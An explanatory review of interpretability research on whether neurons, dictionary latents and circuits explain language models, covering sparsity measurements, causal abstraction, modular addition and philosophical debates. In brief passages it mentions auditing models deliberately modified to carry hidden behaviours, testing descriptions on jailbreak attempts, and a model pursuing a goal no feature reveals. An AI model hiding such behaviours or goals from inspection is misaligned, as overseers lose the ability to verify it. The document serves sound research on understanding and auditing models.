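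Even with thresholds and tools fixed, someone has to decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. Cammarata thinks little depends on that choice and that why things share a neuron matters more. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely.

### Strong activations and short descriptions

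The essay is informal by its own description. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion that followed in November, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLP blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

To check whether weak activations matter, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each token to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that a neuron has most of its influence on later computation when its activation is above its own 97th percentile or below its 3rd. These results partly justify describing neurons by their strong activations, although the first result ranks different neurons' activations at one token, while the second ranks one neuron's activations across many texts.

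They then defined a neuron's functions by the circuits it takes part in. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then grouped similar circuits into "modes". Two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for "Tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

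Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways, including these:

- **Detection.** Given the description, a language model judged whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- **Simulation.** Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. Replacing its strong activations with values predicted from the description repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable.
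- **Writing new text.** A model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy, because few random passages come close to what a specialised neuron detects. Distinguishing a passage about Colorado from one about Utah would be harder than distinguishing it from a recipe. The simulation result is better evidence, since the predicted values have to stand in for the neuron's actual activations at particular tokens. The results on new passages also show that the descriptions apply beyond the texts the agents had seen, at least for the strongest activations. None of these tests measures how well a set of descriptions explains a computation involving thousands of neurons.

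### Judging a neuron by what it writes

A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for two unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model toward saying "John". An automatic description based on when the neuron activates did not mention John. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this example to argue for interpreting neurons by their outputs.

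Two researchers who worked with Anthropic interpreted each neuron's write direction with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a direction makes the model more likely to output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

This figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. A neuron has only one write direction, so it contributes that same direction, with a positive or negative sign, whatever text activates it. It can still contribute two concepts at once if that direction is roughly the sum of the directions for both, but Shone and Dunlap find that this is rare. Their result doesn't show that a neuron activates for only one reason, and explaining why the model said "John" requires knowing which reason applied.

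The lens may also make an output look simpler than it is, because it describes directions by single tokens. Many people share the name "John", and later layers may use other parts of the same direction that the lens doesn't show.

Shone and Dunlap addressed two other objections to using neurons as units. One is that a concept's representation might change from layer to layer, so that neurons in different layers would not be comparable. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The other is that facts are spread over many neurons. This is true, since making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still interpret them individually.

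Neurons have some practical uses even if they are not the network's fundamental units. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), treats a neuron as a steering vector that switches on only in certain contexts. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately modified.

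### Larger models use more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured it in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group looked for the smallest share of neurons that each model had to keep at every token to stay within the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss.

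The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, meaning models without separate experts. In Google's Gemma 3, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
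| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

As models grow, the share of neurons needed therefore falls while the number rises. The falling share suggests that larger models are more selective, but someone explaining what a model does at one token has to deal with the number. Part of the rise may come from the test itself, because larger models have a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase is smaller in absolute terms. But the models' losses differ by much less than a factor of twenty, so this could hardly account for a twentyfold rise.

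These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits. Those circuits only have to preserve the model's preference between two forms of a verb, with every other neuron set to its average value. Here the neurons that are kept have to preserve the whole prediction while all the others are set to zero. A network can need only a few neurons to make one choice but hundreds of thousands to predict the next word in ordinary text.

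The group also questioned how the Goodfire researchers had counted neurons. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12% were enough to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. So the share depends on which neurons researchers count and how they choose which to keep.

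A router can also make expert neurons look more specialised than they are. If an expert receives only tokens from computer code, its neurons will respond only to code, even if they would also respond to other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on the token's identity. The group's measurements also don't test whether neurons have clear meanings, and a study of Cammarata's 90% estimate is still to come.

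### Whether the descriptions hold on unfamiliar text

A neuron's weights, unlike the latents of a learned dictionary, don't depend on which texts a researcher examines, but the description of the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap cite work from 2021 in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) makes this the main objection to the Goodfire results in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Researchers want to understand a model's internals partly to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail in the situations where such behaviour appears. A useful explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

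The post suggests several harder kinds of text. One is a prompt with a newly invented pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, such as observations from a random process with hidden states. Others are strings of random words, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to make a model ignore its safety training. The post includes no experiments, so the objection identifies missing tests but doesn't show that the descriptions fail them.

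Such tests could matter because of recursive generalization. If a neuron first responded to "iy" and later generalized to "do it yourself", a description based on common texts might mention only the phrase. On a string of random letters, the neuron's original response to "iy" could be what matters.

### Training networks to have small circuits

All of these studies test whether ordinary training produces understandable neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to produce such neurons by changing the training. They trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

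Weight sparsity discourages a network from spreading a concept over many neurons, because every neuron that writes or reads part of the concept needs its own connections. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformer instead limits how many neurons are active at once. A network with few active neurons can still have dense weights between them, which make its circuits hard to draw.

The researchers tested their models on simple tasks in Python code and removed as many units as they could while keeping good performance on each task. When sparse and dense models predicted text equally well overall, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

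One task was to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has these steps:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

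The second neuron responds differently at each pole but clearly has one function, distinguishing the two kinds of mark. Describing the poles separately here would hide a simple variable. Because the circuit is small, researchers can also test the explanation. The model still performs the task when they remove everything else, and fails when they remove the circuit.

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They estimated that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, partly because current chips handle scattered nonzero weights badly.

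An ordinary model may not solve a task in the same way as a sparse model that has a clean circuit for it. The researchers therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with extra layers that translate between the two models' activation vectors. In preliminary tests, they changed an understandable unit in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, whose behaviour changed as expected. This method could connect the small circuits to models that people use, but it again relies on a learned translation, which may be wrong.

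## When an account of features and circuits is correct

Researchers can draw a circuit for the same behaviour using neurons, latents or parameter subcomponents as nodes, and every version may reproduce the network's output. To choose between these circuits, they need to know whether the network takes the steps that each one shows. The most developed test is causal abstraction, in which researchers make the same change in the network and in a simpler algorithm, then compare the results. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers it as a common language for the field, partly to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings.

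### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does:

y = (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches (*L*) and whether the right pair matches (*R*), then compares the two results. A trained network holds only activation vectors, so researchers also need an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activation vector in new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to *L* and others to *R*.

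The test, an interchange intervention, has these steps:

1. Run the algorithm and the network on a base input, such as A, A, B, C. Here *L* is true and *R* is false, so the answer is "no".
2. Run both on a source input, such as D, E, F, F. Here *L* is false and *R* is true, so the answer is again "no".
3. In the algorithm's base run, replace *L* with its value from the source run. Now *L* and *R* are both false, and the answer becomes "yes".
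4. In the network's base run, replace the coordinates for *L* with those from the source run, turn the result back into an activation vector, and let the later layers finish.
5. Check whether the network also answers "yes".

Neither input gives "yes" by itself, so the network can't pass by repeating one of its earlier answers. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Researchers usually train the map to maximize this accuracy, then measure it on new pairs of inputs.

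The test checks the features and the circuit together. The map is a hypothesis about features, because it locates each variable in the activation vector, and the algorithm is a hypothesis about the circuit that combines those features. The swaps fail if the map places *L* in the wrong coordinates, but they also fail if the map is right and the network never compares *L* with *R*, so a low score doesn't show which hypothesis is wrong.

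More than one account may get a perfect score. Suppose the network scores the word "red" by the first coordinate of the coloured-shapes layer and "square" by the second. An account with one variable for colour and one for shape correctly predicts what happens when either is swapped between two objects. An account with one variable for each diagonal also works perfectly. For example, adding the red circle's diagonal to a red square gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), so the network scores 2 for "red" and 0 for "square". An algorithm that adds up what the two objects promote predicts the same scores. The diagonal account needs eight edges instead of four, so the only reason to prefer colour and shape is simplicity.

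### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The most restricted kind gives each variable its own neurons. A linear map first rotates the activation vector, so a variable can occupy any set of directions. A nonlinear map uses a reversible neural network, which can bend the activation space. The definition of causal abstraction allows all three.

With no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task provably matches any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. These are mainly that no two inputs produce the same activation vector at any layer and that, for every possible answer, each layer has at least one vector that leads to it. The match is possible because a swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. Nothing determines which activation vector this combination should stand for, so the map can send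 it to one that happens to give the algorithm's answer. The map itself then supplies the algorithm's answers, much like a lookup table.

They showed experimentally that training can find such maps. They gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's one inner variable records the order in which the two names appear. Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn this task. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size.

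A high score is therefore meaningless unless a theory of features limits which maps are allowed. The limit also affects which circuit researchers find. In a small network trained on the matching task, linear maps largely failed to recover *L* and *R* in the third layer, while nonlinear maps recovered them in every layer.

Requiring linear maps is the obvious choice, and during training their accuracy followed the language model's performance more closely than the accuracy of non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't formally justify the requirement. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may learn part of the task too. Researchers who allow only linear maps also can't use the maps' success as independent evidence that networks store variables linearly.

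Another option is to require the map to work on unfamiliar inputs. When the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences, the nonlinear map failed. The proof guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Testing on unfamiliar inputs would therefore exclude many lookup tables without assuming what shape features have, although it wouldn't guarantee a unique answer.

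### Many explanations of one small network

Limiting the maps doesn't remove all the ambiguity. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

Eighty-five circuits computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each had about 536 interpretations as logic gates, all consistent with its activations. A separate search started from two candidate algorithms and tested places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed the swap test perfectly, with 159 successful mappings in total.

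The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when each hidden layer went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem of having many interpretations, since one extra node is a weak reason to reject a completely different account.

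Some of this variety may be real. If a network computes the same thing twice, both circuits are correct, and an account that lists only one is incomplete. The test for circuits was also lenient, because it removed everything outside the circuit and checked only the output. Parameter decomposition has a stricter rule, which requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed. That rule would probably reject many of the 85 circuits. But the networks also passed the swap test in many ways, so a stricter test of circuits would not be enough.

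Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, but a unique explanation matters more to someone who wants to know they have found every mechanism behind a behaviour.

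In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues proposed that researchers state how much ambiguity their evidence leaves. They should first specify the exact quantity they want to know, which statisticians call the estimand. They should then describe the equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish. A quantity is identifiable if it is the same for every hypothesis in that class. Research on refusal shows how the conclusions depend on the evidence:

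| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Researchers can decode refusal there | Whether the layer helps to cause refusal |
| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | This change has an effect on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
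| For one prompt, a different activation would have made the model refuse | A claim about that one run | What would happen on other prompts |

By this standard, ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is located only there. More varied interventions can rule out some of the remaining explanations. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them, but examples in which only one changes might. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

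### Three accounts of modular addition

Modular addition shows what evidence can distinguish between rival accounts. The task is to add two numbers *a* and *b* and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*, as when nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learned this task. The network represents each number *a* as points on circles, (cos *ka*, sin *ka*), for a few frequencies *k*. It scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is correct.

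To get from the separate circles to the sum, the network has to compute products:

cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb

Three accounts of how the MLP block does this followed one another.

The original researchers treated the block as a black box and showed only that products of sines and cosines fit its relevant outputs well, accounting for up to 98.9% of the variance.

Chan later guessed that the neurons approximate the square of a sum and the square of a difference, then subtract the second from the first.

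**An integral.** Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, with Chan among them, found that the neurons together approximate the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over φ from −π to π. Each neuron has its own value of φ, called its phase, and contributes one rectangle to the area.

All three accounts give the block the same inputs and outputs, so no black-box test of the block could distinguish them. The evidence came from the weights of individual neurons. The integral requires each neuron's output phase to be twice its input phase, and the phases to be spread fairly evenly around the circle. Both conditions held in the main model that Yip and colleagues studied, where a straight line fitted the relation between input and output phases with an *R²* above 0.99, and neighbouring phases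 were about 0.05 radians apart.

The squares account gives no reason to expect this pattern. A close approximation of a square would instead need neurons with the same input but different thresholds, as in the network that computes *x*². These models also have fixed, equal attention to *a* and *b*, so each neuron's input has the form *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). No neuron can therefore receive a difference such as cos *ka* − cos *kb*, which the second square would need.

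The neurons' sum differed from the exact integral by 3–5%. Yip and colleagues also used the integral to prove, from the weights alone, an upper limit on this error. The limit was 48–70% of the integral's size, depending on the frequency. That is far larger than the actual error, but the black-box account gives no such limit unless someone checks every input.

The integral account also helped to explain why most neurons have a smaller component at twice their main frequency. By itself, this method gives weak scores for some pairs of numbers, and the smaller component strengthens the correct answer on exactly those pairs.

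The account doesn't fit every network equally well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 models with different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency, and in 78 of those 100, the output phases were close to twice the input phases at every important frequency. The original network also learned its attention instead of having it fixed, so the result doesn't settle how that network multiplies.

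### The same network at two levels

Networks with learned and with fixed attention can use the same features in different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that "clock" and "pizza" circuits both begin by placing *a* and *b* on circles. In a clock circuit, attention helps to multiply the coordinates to produce the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles. In a pizza circuit, attention only adds the two points, and the MLP block does the remaining computation.

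McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Similarly, each neuron in these networks responds to a group of related answers, and the correct answer is the one that the active neurons' groups share. The researchers predicted from this theory that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of *p*, and confirmed it across several architectures.

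They compare this with breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures without changing the algorithm. Clock and pizza are therefore two circuits at the level of attention and neurons but one at a more abstract level, so a claim that an account is correct has to specify the level.

Even at a fixed level, the choice of features can hide or reveal a circuit. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication used waves suited to addition, and found that networks used every frequency and seemed to have no simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead uses the fact that, modulo a prime *p*, every nonzero number is a power of a single base, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents. With *p* = 7 and base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which leaves remainder 5. When the researchers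 arranged the numbers by exponent, they found that the network used only a few frequencies and its neurons fell into clear groups.

A clean algorithm that solves the task can still misdescribe the network. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) measured the frequencies and phases in the weights of networks trained on modular arithmetic, then replaced all the weights with ideal waves that had those values. This raised accuracy from 0.40% to 95.8%. The idealised version didn't describe what the original networks did, since they got nearly everything wrong. As with the untrained language models, an analysis can supply an ability that the network lacks. The paper's conclusion that the networks had already learned much of the right algorithm is still reasonable, because the frequencies and phases came from their weights.

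### Following a rule without storing it

A network trained on modular addition explicitly represents numbers as points on circles, but no unit stores the rule for adding. Smith of Google DeepMind uses cases like this to argue that circuits may be more basic than features. Smith draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected the assumption that a system must explicitly represent everything it knows.

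A chess player who finds a knight's legal moves by consulting a mental chessboard still has to work out where the knight can go on that board, which is nearly the same problem. Storing a statement of the rule only postpones the problem, because something then has to read the statement and apply it. At some point a process must produce the right moves without consulting another representation. Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit. A network could have it through many small circuits and rules of thumb, with no direction that represents how knights move.

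Tacit knowledge can also come from a procedure. Suppose the chess program AlphaZero selects a move because a long search found better positions after it. Some variable probably holds the decision, but the reason for it may exist only in the search as a whole.

Smith sees a similar regress in explanations that rely on concept features. If a model understands a concept because it activates a feature for that concept, we can ask how the feature understands it. For example, finding a feature for Arabic doesn't explain how a network recognises Arabic. The network might detect the letters of the alphabet or respond to grammar. These are very different mechanisms, and the difference lies in the circuit that computes the feature.

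The same applies to what a feature does after it activates. Smith adapts Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use, and suggests that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. While studying how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, Smith found latents that seemed to indicate whether a noun was singular or plural, but the examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something more specific. A label based on those examples would have missed their role in this circuit.

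On this view, features are sometimes a by-product of circuits, and a complete list of features could leave out what matters most. An animal can behave in ways that spread its genes without representing that aim anywhere. A model might likewise pursue a goal that no feature represents, in which case checking its features one by one could not prove it safe.

Defenders of explicit features can accept much of this. The regress is a problem only for the claim that a feature *understands* something. A variable in an ordinary program understands nothing, but it helps explain what the program does because one instruction writes it and another reads it. The regress ends with operations as simple as a dot product. In the Dallas experiment, replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento, so the features explained part of the behaviour whether or not anything understood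 them.

Tacit rules also need information to operate on. A circuit that moves knights correctly has to receive the knight's position, and AlphaZero's search has to keep track of the positions it examines. Causal abstraction can represent explicit knowledge as the value of a variable and a tacit rule as the function that computes one variable from others. Storing a variable separately, in its own direction, also makes it easy for later layers to combine it with many others or base a decision on it alone.

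According to this reply, circuits and features depend on each other, so neither comes first. But the reply doesn't support the strong linear representation hypothesis, that every variable is a direction. It also doesn't guarantee that a particular goal or piece of knowledge is a variable rather than part of a function.

### Parts of meaning or relations between words

Philosophers have had a related argument about whether words get their meanings from smaller parts or from their relations to other words. The second view is a form of holism. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks which view language models support. On the first view, the vector for "king" would combine features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". On the second, its meaning would depend on how close it is to the vectors for words such as "queen" and "prince".

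SAEs seem to be evidence for parts, because they rebuild activation vectors by adding latents. Grindrod replies that this doesn't show that the parts have meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten columns, we could rebuild many words from the same columns. We could learn about the font and layout from the columns, but nothing about what the words mean. People can interpret latents, which is some evidence for parts, but many latents are too specific to be building blocks. In one dictionary, the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* mainly activated a latent for forms of "grow", which leaves little for the other latents to add.

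Jerry Fodor raised an older problem with breaking meanings into parts. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, the something else should also be a possible meaning, but it is hard to imagine what it could be without colour. Fodor and Ernest Lepore also criticised holism, arguing that two words may be close together in one space and far apart in another, with nothing to decide which space is right. Grindrod answers that two spaces represent a word in the same way to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both.

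Grindrod concludes that latents are more like additional words than parts of words, and that holism can include them as long as they are countable. There would be infinitely many features if every direction between two features were another feature, but Grindrod doubts that anything meaningful lies between, for example, "salt" and "air conditioning". That seems right for those two, though character counts and times of the week do have meaningful values in between. Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous.

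These arguments count against treating latents as the basic parts of word meanings, but not against treating features as variables. A counter that determines when a network stops would not appear in a dictionary of word meanings, but the network still computes with it. Holism about words also differs from Smith's view of meaning as use, because two networks could place all their words at the same distances from each other and then use them differently.

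### Defining circuits without features

If features depend on circuits, researchers need a definition of circuits that doesn't begin with a list of features. Méloux and colleagues define a circuit as any part of the network's graph of neurons that connects some inputs to some outputs. Researchers interpret the circuit afterwards by mapping groups of neurons to the variables of an algorithm. This definition doesn't presuppose features, but all 85 XOR circuits satisfied it, so researchers need a further criterion to choose between them.

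Parameter decomposition also starts from mechanisms and derives features from them. Tigges and colleagues take neurons as given but use circuits to determine what each one does, which is close to treating a neuron's meaning as its use. Both methods still require an initial choice of units or of a measure of simplicity.

Following earlier work by Gross and colleagues, Yip and colleagues judge an explanation by how much computation it takes to prove something about the network's behaviour with its help. A lookup table doesn't help, because checking it takes as much computation as running the network on every input. The integral is better because it gives a limit on the error for all inputs at once. The criterion doesn't mention features, so it would count any set of them as good if it made such proofs shorter or their limits tighter, whether the features were directions, curves or something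 else. So far, researchers have applied it only to very small networks, and even there the proved limit on the error was at least about ten times the actual error.
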